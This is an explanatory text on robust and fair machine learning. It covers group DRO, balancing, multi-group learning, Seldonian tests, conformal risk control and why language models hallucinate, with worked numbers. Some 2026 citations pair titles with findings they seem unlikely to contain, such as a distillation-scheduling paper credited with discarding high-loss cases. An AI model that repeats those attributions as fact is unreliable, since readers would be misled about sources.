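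Under group DRO with strong weight decay, accuracy on Waterbirds still fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the size of the group and the developer chooses C. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

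### Is simple balancing as good?

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same total weight in training, either by drawing from each group equally often or by discarding cases until all groups are as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared both methods with group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Besides Waterbirds and the portraits, they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model labels as toxic or not, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for detecting contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

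| Method | Portraits | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing from groups equally | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding cases | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because few sentences there contain a negation word, so a model cannot rely mainly on that shortcut. Discarding cases removes this weak shortcut, but it leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, and the loss of data largely cancels the gain. On Waterbirds, discarding cases still works well, though it leaves only 224 of 4,795 images. The method also trains about seven times faster than group DRO and hardly depends on regularisation.

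Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported with standard settings. Choosing the model by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about 15 points for both ordinary training and group DRO. That drop is about twice the 7-point difference between the two methods, so a developer with only a few group labels should use them for validation.

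*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why discarding data helps linear classifiers that separate the training cases perfectly. Training tends to put the boundary halfway between the nearest points of the two classes, and the larger class usually has points further from its centre. Among 10,000 normally distributed cases, the most extreme one in a given direction is typically 3.9 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 2.5 among 100 cases. The boundary therefore lies about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the small class. Discarding cases from the larger class until the two are equal in size moves the boundary back to the middle. If the cases are spread evenly over a fixed range, both classes reach the edge of the range and discarding makes no difference.

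Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting the methods had no group labels, so group DRO used the classes as its groups. It raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, from 59.9% to 64.5%, but more than half of that gain came from one dataset of chest X-rays. The best methods, at about 66%, trained a network normally and then retrained only its final layer on balanced data.

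Such methods helped on some problems but not others. Balancing the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with a shortcut and by 11.9 points where one class was much rarer than another. It made no difference where some groups were merely small, and slightly lowered accuracy where some groups were missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case *precision*, the share of cases given a label for which that label is correct. A medical model, for example, could miss fewer sick patients in the worst group but raise more false alarms.

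### The cost to other groups

If only one model minimizes the average loss, any objective that selects a different model will give at least one group a higher loss. Otherwise, the different model's average loss would be at least as low, and the first model would not be the only minimizer. In the constant example, moving the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.56 for one case in ten and raises it by 0.24 for the other nine.

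Whether the trade is bad depends on how much the losses matter to the people who bear them, which this argument does not address. The argument also holds only for expected loss within a fixed feasible set. A model fitted to a sample does not exactly minimize expected loss, so changing the objective can sometimes reduce the expected loss of every group. New inputs or a larger feasible set can too.

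Developers can stop short of the lowest worst-group loss. Diana and colleagues also minimise the average loss subject to a limit γ on every group's loss. In the constant example, lowering the limit from 0.81 to 0.49 raises the average loss by only 0.04, while lowering it further to 0.25 adds another 0.12. A developer can plot the average loss against γ before choosing a limit.

Such a limit is essential for false alarms, because a model that never flags anyone has a false alarm rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues used records of 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The overall error rate was 44% when they allowed no false alarms in any group, and 39% when they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 5% in each group.

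### Making everyone worse off

Some developers try to give all groups the same error rate instead. Philosophers call the standard objection to such policies *levelling down*, because equality can be achieved by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Diana and colleagues show that equal error rates can require this. Suppose a model has the same error rate e in every group. A model that minimises worst-group error must have an error rate of at most e in every group, because otherwise the equal-error model would have a lower worst-group error. No group therefore does better under equality.

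On the Florida records, with groups defined by race and by sex, the model with the lowest worst-group error had error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. The equal-error model had rates of 38% to 39%, so every group did worse than under the first model. These are training errors, and another algorithm might have equalised them at a lower rate. But with the same feasible set, no equal-error model could have had a lower error for any group than the first model. When Diana and colleagues forecast bicycle rentals in Seoul, equalising the errors across seasons made the forecasts worse in winter and autumn and no better in spring or summer.

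Equal error rates may still matter where people compete for the same places, because an accurate prediction for one applicant can then put another at a disadvantage. The argument about each group's own error rate does not address this reason to care about the gap between groups.

Minimising worst-group loss can also leave other groups with higher losses than necessary. Once the worst group's loss is as low as possible, the other groups' losses do not affect the objective as long as they stay below that level. Diana and colleagues therefore choose the model with the lowest average loss among those with the lowest worst-group loss.

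### Noise and wrong labels

The cases with the highest loss include those with wrong labels. Suppose the outcomes of 1 in the constant example are typing errors and every true outcome is 0. Minimizing the average loss then gives a prediction that is off by 0.1, but minimizing the average over the worst 10% of cases gives one that is off by 0.5.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, training on the tail average gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.8% across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, it gave 48.2%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. The benchmark does not show how much of these differences was due to wrong labels.

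*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one response, which is to discard a share of the cases with the highest loss. But wrong labels and rare cases that the model handles badly can both produce a high loss, so this can remove the cases the tail average is meant to help. If only a few hundred cases have a high loss, the developer can ask experts to check their labels before discarding any.

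Worst-group loss is less sensitive to isolated errors, because each group loss is an average. A single wrong label among 1,000 cases changes the group's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. But errors can concentrate in small groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes tests in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong. If there are two classes and 60% of a group's labels are wrong, a model that fits those labels as well as possible is wrong about most of the group. Giving the group more weight is meant to help its members, but in this case it makes the model worse for them.

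### Groups that nobody listed

Group DRO covers only the groups that the developer lists. Suppose three equally large groups of patients have appointments of exactly 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the clinic must make one forecast for all of them. Minimizing the average loss gives a forecast of 20 minutes, with losses of 100, 0 and 100. If the clinic lists only the last two groups, minimizing the worst-group loss gives a forecast of 25 minutes. The largest loss among the listed groups falls from 100 to 25, but the loss of the unlisted group rises from 100 to 225.

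Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a general version of this. In any population divided into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission has one of two effects. Either the model with the lowest average loss is already the best for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not change anything, or group DRO can pick a model that is worse for the omitted group than the one from ordinary training. Group DRO can still help when groups are omitted. In tests on CivilComments, they gave it the labels for one identity at a time, such as comments about Muslims, and measured accuracy across all identities. Worst-group accuracy was between 63% and 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

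Several methods try to do without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way, then find cases where it gives the right label a low probability. They adjust the final layer only along the few directions in which the features of those cases vary most. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% without any group labels. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Many of their figures for older methods are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence about those methods.

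The same paper shows that such methods can sharply lower worst-group accuracy when ordinary training already does well on every group. On a registry of heart patients, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. A method that retrains with extra copies of the cases it first got wrong reached only 67.2%, and one that reweights cases by their loss reached 52.7%. The new method reached 94.2%, but that gain could be due to chance.

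*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also found its own groups during training. It narrowly beat group DRO on images of skin lesions but did worse than some other methods on handwritten digits. Developers who train without group labels often still need them to choose the final model, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes about all the methods it compares. When no group labels are available, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest accuracy in its worst class. On six datasets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short.

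### Many overlapping groups

*Multi-group learning* requires more than a low worst-group loss. In every group on a list, a single predictor must do nearly as well as the benchmark model that does best in that group. The groups may overlap, but the inputs must show which groups each case belongs to, so the groups can't be defined by the outcome, as the groups in the constant example are.

Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, build such a predictor from pairs of a model and a group. Each pair is active only for cases in its group. The algorithm goes through the training cases one by one and shifts weight towards the active pairs whose models had low losses. For a new case, it chooses one of the models at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights of the pairs active for that case. With F models, G groups, n cases and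 a group that makes up a share p of the population, the group's excess loss is at most about

√(ln(F × G)/(np)),

leaving out constants and smaller terms. With 1,000 models, 100 groups, 100,000 cases and a group share of 1%, this is 0.107. Increasing the number of groups to 10,000 raises it only to 0.127, because that number is inside a logarithm. The size of each group matters much more, and a group four times as large has half the excess.

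Sun and colleagues prove that the excess can shrink much faster, in proportion to ln(F × G)/(np), which is about 0.012 for the 100 groups in this example. This requires, roughly, that the group's best model beat its rivals by a clear margin in every part of the group, not just in the group as a whole. A part is a set of cases with the same group memberships. Their algorithm does not need to know which groups meet the condition. They also show that using a separate model for every combination of memberships does badly when there are many groups, because each model then has too few cases.

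A related aim, *multicalibration*, is for predictions to be right on average within every group and at every level of prediction. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that, for predictions of a single number, a constant times (1/ε³ + ln G/ε²) cases are enough for an error of ε with G groups. With ε = 0.1, the expression in parentheses is 1,000 for one group and about 2,400 for a million groups. In theory, then, adding groups requires few extra cases, but neither result helps much with a group that has only a few dozen members in the data.

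### When the plain average is the better choice

If the same model is best for every group, a change of weights only wastes data. Suppose the clinic has 900 cases from one group and 100 from another, with the same mean and variance, and wants to estimate the mean. If the small group gets a total weight of λ, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

λ²/100 + (1 − λ)²/900.

This is smallest at λ = 0.1, the weight the plain average gives. With equal weights for the two groups, the 1,000 cases are only as informative as 360 cases with the usual weights. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, reach the same conclusion for a broader class of models.

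Asiaee and Aryan also consider a group that makes up 10% of the training data but will make up 30% of future cases. The target is still an average, so the developer doesn't need worst-group loss. The plain average over the training data would give the group too little weight, but a weight of 0.3 would make the model depend too much on a small number of cases. They show that the best weight by their error bound lies between 0.1 and 0.3. It moves towards 0.3 as the groups' best models differ more and as the amount of data grows. A developer can try several weights and choose the one with the lowest loss on validation data weighted to match the future mix.

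The average is also the natural objective when one party bears all the losses and the mix of cases is stable, as with the warehouse that forecasts its own stock. It is safer when a small group's labels are unreliable, because giving the group more weight also gives its wrong labels more weight.

A developer can keep the average as the objective and still collect enough data from small groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* points out that a developer can choose how heavily to sample a group separately from how much weight to give its errors. The clinic can therefore recruit extra patients from a small group for training, as it would for an audit, without giving the group's errors more weight in the average.

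## Keeping the average and adding tested limits

A developer who wants to prevent one particular harm can keep low average loss as the training objective. The developer can then accept the trained model only if separate data show that it probably respects a *behavioural constraint*, a limit on a stated kind of unwanted behaviour.

In the résumé example, the line with the lowest squared error, 2x/3, under-predicts group A and over-predicts group B, so the groups' mean signed errors differ by 0.67. An employer might want this gap to be at most 0.1. Someone who knew the whole population could calculate that only lines with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05 meet this limit, and restrict the feasible set to those lines. The employer has only a sample of past applicants, so it cannot calculate this range.

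### Why a penalty is hard to set

A common approach is to add a penalty to the objective, so that training minimises

expected squared error + λ × |gap|.

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters relative to the error. A line through the origin with a slope s of at most 1 has an expected squared error of 2(1 − s)² + s² and a gap of size 2(1 − s). For λ up to 1, the penalised sum is smallest at s = (2 + λ)/3, and the gap disappears when λ reaches 1.

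| λ | Slope | Size of gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.425 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A λ of 0.85 gives the gap the employer wants. Halving λ leaves a gap almost four times as large, and doubling it raises the squared error by 10% to remove a gap that was already acceptable.

In simulations of this example, Thomas and colleagues needed a λ of about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. The penalty as they wrote it would require only 0.85. Penalising the square of the gap would require 4.25, so their program may have used something closer to that. In the 2017 version of the paper, they warn that choosing half or twice the right λ causes the same two problems as in the table. They found their value by simulating many training sets from a known population, which an employer cannot do.

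The right λ also depends on how noisy the résumé scores are. A gap of 0.1 requires a λ of about 0.14 if the noise has a variance of 0.25, and 3.7 if the variance is 4. The limit of 0.1 is easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as aptitude, so the employer can judge whether an error of that size matters.

Even a well-chosen λ controls only the gap in the sample. Suppose the employer has 50 applicants from each group and sets λ high enough to make the sample gap exactly zero. The gap among future applicants will typically be about 0.2 in one direction or the other, and will exceed 0.1 for about 60% of such samples. Raising λ further does not help, because the sample gap is already zero.

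### What the Seldonian guarantee means

Thomas and colleagues propose putting the limit on the training algorithm instead of on individual models. They look for an algorithm a that does well on the objective and satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the whole training set, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it. The function g measures the unwanted behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. For the employer, g is the size of the gap minus 0.1. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable model, such as 5%. Algorithms that meet this condition are called *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels whose predictions about society hold only with high probability.

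Only the training set D is random in this condition, and any particular line either has a gap above 0.1 or does not. If many employers each drew their own training set from the same population and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would get an unacceptable line. This probability differs from the chance of harm to one person. For example, a hospital could define g so that a tumour classifier is unacceptable if it misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The 0.1% is then a share of malignant tumours, while δ limits the share of training sets that lead to an unacceptable classifier.

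The algorithm may also return "no solution found", which always counts as acceptable. If it returns a model for only one training set in ten, half of those models could be unacceptable without breaking the 5% limit. Someone who receives a model therefore cannot conclude from the guarantee that it has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

Each constraint has its own δ. A user with five constraints can set each δ to 1%, and the union bound then keeps the total chance of a violation to at most 5%.

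### How the algorithm works

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on the method, describes one way to meet the condition:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts. In their regression experiments, Thomas and colleagues used 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. Using only the first part, find the model with the lowest average loss among those likely to pass the test. This is the *candidate*.
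3. Using only the second part, calculate an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test in steps 3 and 4. However badly the algorithm chooses the candidate, an unacceptable one passes with probability at most δ, provided that the bound is valid and the second part of the data played no role in the choice. The choice still matters because a candidate chosen only for the lowest average loss, without considering the constraint, would usually fail the test.

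To predict whether a model will pass, the algorithm calculates the bound from the first part of the data, as if that part were as large as the second. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, because the algorithm picks the model that looks best on the same data. UMass Amherst therefore doubles the margin of error in step 2 and calls this "a hack". The doubling affects how often the algorithm finds a solution but not the guarantee.

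Suppose the candidate in the résumé example is the line with a slope of 1, and its gap on the test data is exactly zero. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With n test cases per group, the standard error of the gap is √(2/n). The gap can be too large in either direction, so the algorithm allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which makes the margin about 1.96 standard errors.

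| Test cases per group | Upper bound on the size of the gap | Result with a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.124 | No solution found |
| 2,000 | 0.062 | Line returned |

The line's true gap is zero both times, but 500 cases are too few to establish that it is below 0.1. Even with 2,000 cases per group, the observed gap usually differs from zero, and the line passes about 77% of the time. A line with a true gap just above 0.1 passes only about 2.5% of the time.

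This calculation uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average being tested is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. A fully Seldonian version can use Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs far more data. If errors can range from −3 to 3, the difference between two errors, one from each group, can range from −6 to 6. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is 0.36 under Hoeffding's inequality and 0.062 under the t-test. In the simulations, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time, and the Seldonian one needed about 300,000. Both kept the share of unacceptable lines below 5%.

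### Results on students' grades

Thomas and colleagues applied the quasi-Seldonian algorithm to the Brazilian students' grades, where ordinary algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. They set the limit on the gap at 0.05 grade points on a four-point scale and δ at 5%. The table shows the mean signed error for women minus that for men.

| Method | Gap in grade points |
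|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Regression with the test | 0.03 |
| Regression with the test and a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Regression with the test and a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The versions with the test had a slightly higher squared error than ordinary regression, so they did not improve predictions for everyone. A penalty with λ = 1 worked nearly as well as the test, but one with λ = 0.1 barely reduced the gap, and a university would not know in advance which value to use. With the test, the gap stayed within the limit for both values of λ.

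This experiment is weak evidence for the 95% guarantee. Thomas and colleagues trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the algorithm with the test always returned a solution. But the training sets were almost identical to one another, so the runs provide little more evidence than a single run would.

Their classification experiment is a better check, because they drew 250 separate training samples of each size from the same students. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. They repeated the experiment with five definitions of fairness:

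| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to succeed | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in the share of successful students that the model misses | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in the share of unsuccessful students predicted to succeed | 0.2 |
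| Equalized odds | Differences in both kinds of error | 0.35 |

An algorithm cannot estimate a ratio such as disparate impact by averaging over individual cases, so it first finds a confidence interval for the share of each group that receives the favorable outcome. Suppose the interval is 40% to 44% for women and 46% to 50% for men. The lowest ratio consistent with these intervals is 40/50, or 0.8, so the model just passes a limit of 0.8.

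The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated the chosen limit in fewer than 5% of trials for all five definitions and all sample sizes. Ordinary classifiers usually violated it. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated it for at least one definition. Neither was built for all five definitions, so the comparison is partly unfair to them, but both often failed on small samples even with definitions they were built for. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers were more reliable on small samples, but they often returned no solution there and were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, their accuracy was close to that of the best alternatives.

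The tolerances were illustrative, and some were generous. With a tolerance of 0.2 for equal opportunity, for example, a model could miss 10% of successful men and 30% of successful women and still pass. People have to decide what limit a test should enforce.

### Insulin doses in a simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, a program calculated each dose as

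(blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR,

where CF and CR are settings that have to suit the individual. Suppose the simulated patient has a blood sugar of 158 mg/dL, a target of 108, and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates. With a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. These settings are close to the best ones for that patient. With a CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5, the dose is about 12.1 units, and these settings often caused low blood sugar.

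The researchers used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing such treatments. They assumed that a doctor had proposed a range for each setting and that the patient used new random settings within those ranges each day. The algorithm then chose among 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the doctor's. Its objective was the average daily reward, which fell with the squared distance of blood sugar from the target. Readings below the target counted twice as much as equally distant readings above it.

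An algorithm that simply chose the range with the highest estimated reward often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. This happens because of the same selection effect that makes the lowest training loss too optimistic. With 20 days of data, only about five fall within any one narrow range, and results vary widely from day to day, so a range may have the highest estimate just because those few days happened to go well. A heavier penalty for low blood sugar would not fix this, because the algorithm would still have to estimate the penalised reward from the same few days.

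The quasi-Seldonian version had the same objective but could choose a new range only if a test showed, at a set confidence level, that low blood sugar would not get worse than under the doctor's range. Because it tested all 27 ranges on data from the same days, it used a stricter confidence level for each, as the union bound requires. In 200 simulated trials, it never increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found a new range after about a month, often after about 75 days, and always after about five months. Until it found one, the patient kept the doctor's range.

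By about 75 days, the ordinary algorithm was also increasing low blood sugar in no more than about 5% of trials. For this patient, waiting 75 days would have prevented most of the harm, but a doctor would not know how long to wait for a particular patient. The results were similar for all ten adults in the simulator. With each of four constraints, the tested algorithm stayed well below the 5% limit, while the ordinary one often violated the constraint.

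Both algorithms increased the time the first patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. They checked all 27 ranges, and each one either increased high blood sugar or lowered the average reward. They do not recommend their algorithm for real patients, who would need a more sophisticated dosing formula that accounts for factors such as earlier injections and exercise.

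### Limits on the consequences of predictions

The grade experiments limit errors that a developer can measure on existing records. Limiting a prediction's effects on people is harder, because a new model may lead to different decisions from the ones in the records. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2025 conference paper by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, addresses this with an algorithm called THEIA. For each past case, THEIA needs the old model's prediction, the probability with which the model made it, and a measure of what happened to the person afterwards.

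THEIA gives more weight to past cases in which the new model would be more likely than the old one to make the same prediction. If the old model approved a loan with probability 0.5 and the new one would approve it with probability 0.8, the recorded consequence counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times. If the new model would approve it with probability 0.1, the consequence counts 0.2 times. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the old model sometimes made every prediction that the new one might make. If the old model always rejected a certain kind of applicant, the data don't show what happens when such people get loans.

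THEIA then splits the data, chooses a candidate and tests it, as in the algorithm above. If the candidate differs greatly from the old model, a few cases get very large weights. This widens the margin of error and makes the candidate likely to fail, so the test favours small changes.

Weber and colleagues tried THEIA on two tasks, predicting whether young people leaving foster care would find full-time work and whether borrowers would miss payments. In each task, they limited the average harm to two groups, with δ at 10%. Every model that THEIA returned met both limits, while the methods they compared it with consistently failed at least one. On the foster-care task, THEIA was about 90% accurate with little data, slightly below the other methods, but it caught up as the data grew. It returned a model 90% of the time when it had about an eighth of the available data.

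Weber and colleagues used real foster-care records but generated the consequences with a formula that combined the prediction with random noise whose mean and variance depended on race. The results show that the statistical method works when predictions have such effects, but not that any real prediction helped or harmed anyone. The comparison methods were also at a disadvantage because they enforced ordinary fairness definitions, which do not take later consequences into account.

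A developer could use the same approach when training a language model on human feedback. Training would maximise an average helpfulness score, and the developer would release the model only if an upper bound on its average harm score, measured on new prompts, was low enough. The bound would protect users only if the harm score was a good proxy for harm.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* limits a model's loss by making its answers less specific instead of rejecting the model. For example, a program that grades eye disease from photographs could answer "mild or moderate" when its prediction is uncertain. An answer that covers more grades is more likely to include the right one but is less useful.

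Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, study how to apply such a limit to each group separately. Let B be the largest possible loss on one case, α the limit on a group's expected loss, and n the number of that group's cases set aside for calibration. The method uses the smallest answer sets for which

(total loss on the n cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the next patient, whose loss is unknown but cannot exceed B. If the n + 1 patients come in random order, the next patient is no more likely than any other to have a high loss, so the expected loss for the next patient is at most α.

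Suppose the loss is 1 when the set leaves out the correct grade and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 10%. With 99 calibration patients, the sets may leave out the correct grade for at most nine, because (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10. With eight patients, even no misses gives (0 + 1)/9 = 0.11, which is above the limit, so the program has to list every grade for everyone in the group. Aldirawi and Guo prove that for a group this small, any fixed rule, not just their formula, must list every grade when the calibration cases have no losses, if the rule uses only the group's own cases and works for every distribution.

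Nine patients are enough to avoid this. But the guarantee is weaker than the Seldonian one, because it holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration patients and no tied scores, the true miss rate typically varies by about three percentage points from sample to sample and exceeds 10% for nearly half the samples. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own miss rate is at most 10% needs at least 29 patients, even if the program misses none of them.

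When groups overlap, a program can combine the answer sets calibrated for each group a patient belongs to. This keeps the guarantee for every group but can make the sets larger than necessary. The program can instead calibrate the final sets directly, using one threshold strict enough for all the groups. Aldirawi and Guo find that neither approach is always more efficient, since a single threshold can be too cautious for groups that are easy to classify.

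The method requires a loss that never increases when the set gets larger. It can limit missed diagnoses, but it cannot directly limit the gap between two groups' mean signed errors, because that gap can rise or fall as the set grows.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these methods protect only against harms that somebody has defined and measured, as the rise in high blood sugar shows. Most of the constraints are also averages, so they can hide problems just as the average loss can. Weber and colleagues describe versions of THEIA that limit the variance or the tail average instead, but the user still has to choose the right measure.

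The guarantees also depend on the usual assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the test data. After collecting the data for their loan experiment, Weber and colleagues changed how predictions affected borrowers, and THEIA still met the limits. This is encouraging for the kind of change they simulated, but their theorem does not cover it.

The test is hard to pass when a group has few test cases. In the résumé example, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of test cases in the two groups. If group B has only 100 test cases, the margin is at least 0.196 however many cases group A has. A margin of 0.1 requires at least 385 cases from each group, and considerably more from one group if the other is near that minimum. Refusing the model protects a small group from an untested system, but it can also delay an improvement for everyone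 until the employer collects more data.

Approximate tests can fail badly when the harm is rare, because their margin is zero if the test cases contain no errors. Suppose the limit on serious errors is 1% of cases, and the user wants a model that exceeds it to have at most a 5% chance of passing. A model that makes serious errors in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of making none in 100 test cases, so it has at least a 13% chance of passing. An exact test for yes-or-no errors would require at least 299 cases without a serious error to pass a model.

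A developer can also undermine a valid test by reusing its data to test another candidate after the result is "no solution found". If 20 unacceptable candidates each have an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Each new attempt therefore needs either new test data or a stricter confidence level that allows for a number of candidates chosen in advance, as in the insulin experiment.

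Finally, the user needs an acceptable fallback when the algorithm finds no solution. The simulated patient could keep the doctor's settings, but Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work where a new decision is unavoidable. The existing system may also be harmful. For example, if a hospital's algorithm predicts cost instead of illness and a proposed replacement fails the test, keeping the old algorithm also keeps its bias. The hospital should therefore apply the same test to the system it already uses.

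## Average loss in training and grading language models

Developers train language models on log loss, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, minimises the average of this loss over an enormous collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that the token losses in a document add up to −ln of the probability the model gives to the whole document. A lower average therefore means the model gives more probability to the texts people wrote.

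Average loss is a poor guide to the loss on any single token. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token hospital letter determines whether the patient should stop taking a drug. If the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 5, the model's probability for the right token falls from 90% to 0.7%, but the average loss rises by only 4.9/1,000, or about 0.005. The model could offset this by raising its probability for each of the other 999 tokens by half a percent of its value, for example from 40% to 40.2%.

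A good prediction of text can also be a false statement. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes a whole sentence like this unprompted, the sentence is almost certainly false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

### Why a good fit to text produces falsehoods

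*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. The argument concerns models that fit the distribution of text well. A model that always answers "I don't know" or only repeats its training text never makes errors, but it fits that distribution badly.

Consider a finite collection of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The argument has three steps:

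1. Set up a classification task, "Is this statement valid?" Half the test cases are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors drawn at random.
2. Turn the language model into a classifier for this task. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
3. Compare the classifier's mistakes with the falsehoods that the model generates.

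The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − V/E − δ.

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of text.

The factor of 2 applies to both kinds of classification mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the left side as to the classification error rate. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text, they add 15 points to the classification error rate, because valid statements are half the test. When δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. At most V of these are valid, each with a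 probability of at most 1/E, so they account for no more than V/E, and the rest of the 30% goes to errors.

Training on log loss tends to make δ small. If the model gave a total probability of 60% to statements that make up 70% of real text, scaling up their probabilities would lower the average loss. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore end up with δ near zero. Having δ near zero is a weak form of *calibration*, which means, for example, that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

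The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Every probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates and gets the valid half of the test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate would be 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

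### Facts that appear only once

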